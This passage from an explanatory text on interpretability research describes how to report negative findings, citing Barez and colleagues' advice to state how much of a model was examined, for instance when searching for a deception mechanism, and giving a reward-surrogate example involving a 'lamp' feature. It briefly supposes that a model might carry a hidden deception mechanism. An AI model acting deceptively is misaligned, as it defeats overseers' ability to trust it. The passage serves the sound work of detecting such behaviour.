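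Without that proof, researchers have to report the scope of a negative finding. Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of the model was examined. For example, researchers would write that they found no deception mechanism among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of writing that none exists. For a reward surrogate, they might write, "None of 100 trees fitted to 50,000 states from three agents used the lamp, and changing the lamp in those states moved the network's reward by at most 0.02." The lamp might still affect the network's reward in states that a fourth agent would reach.
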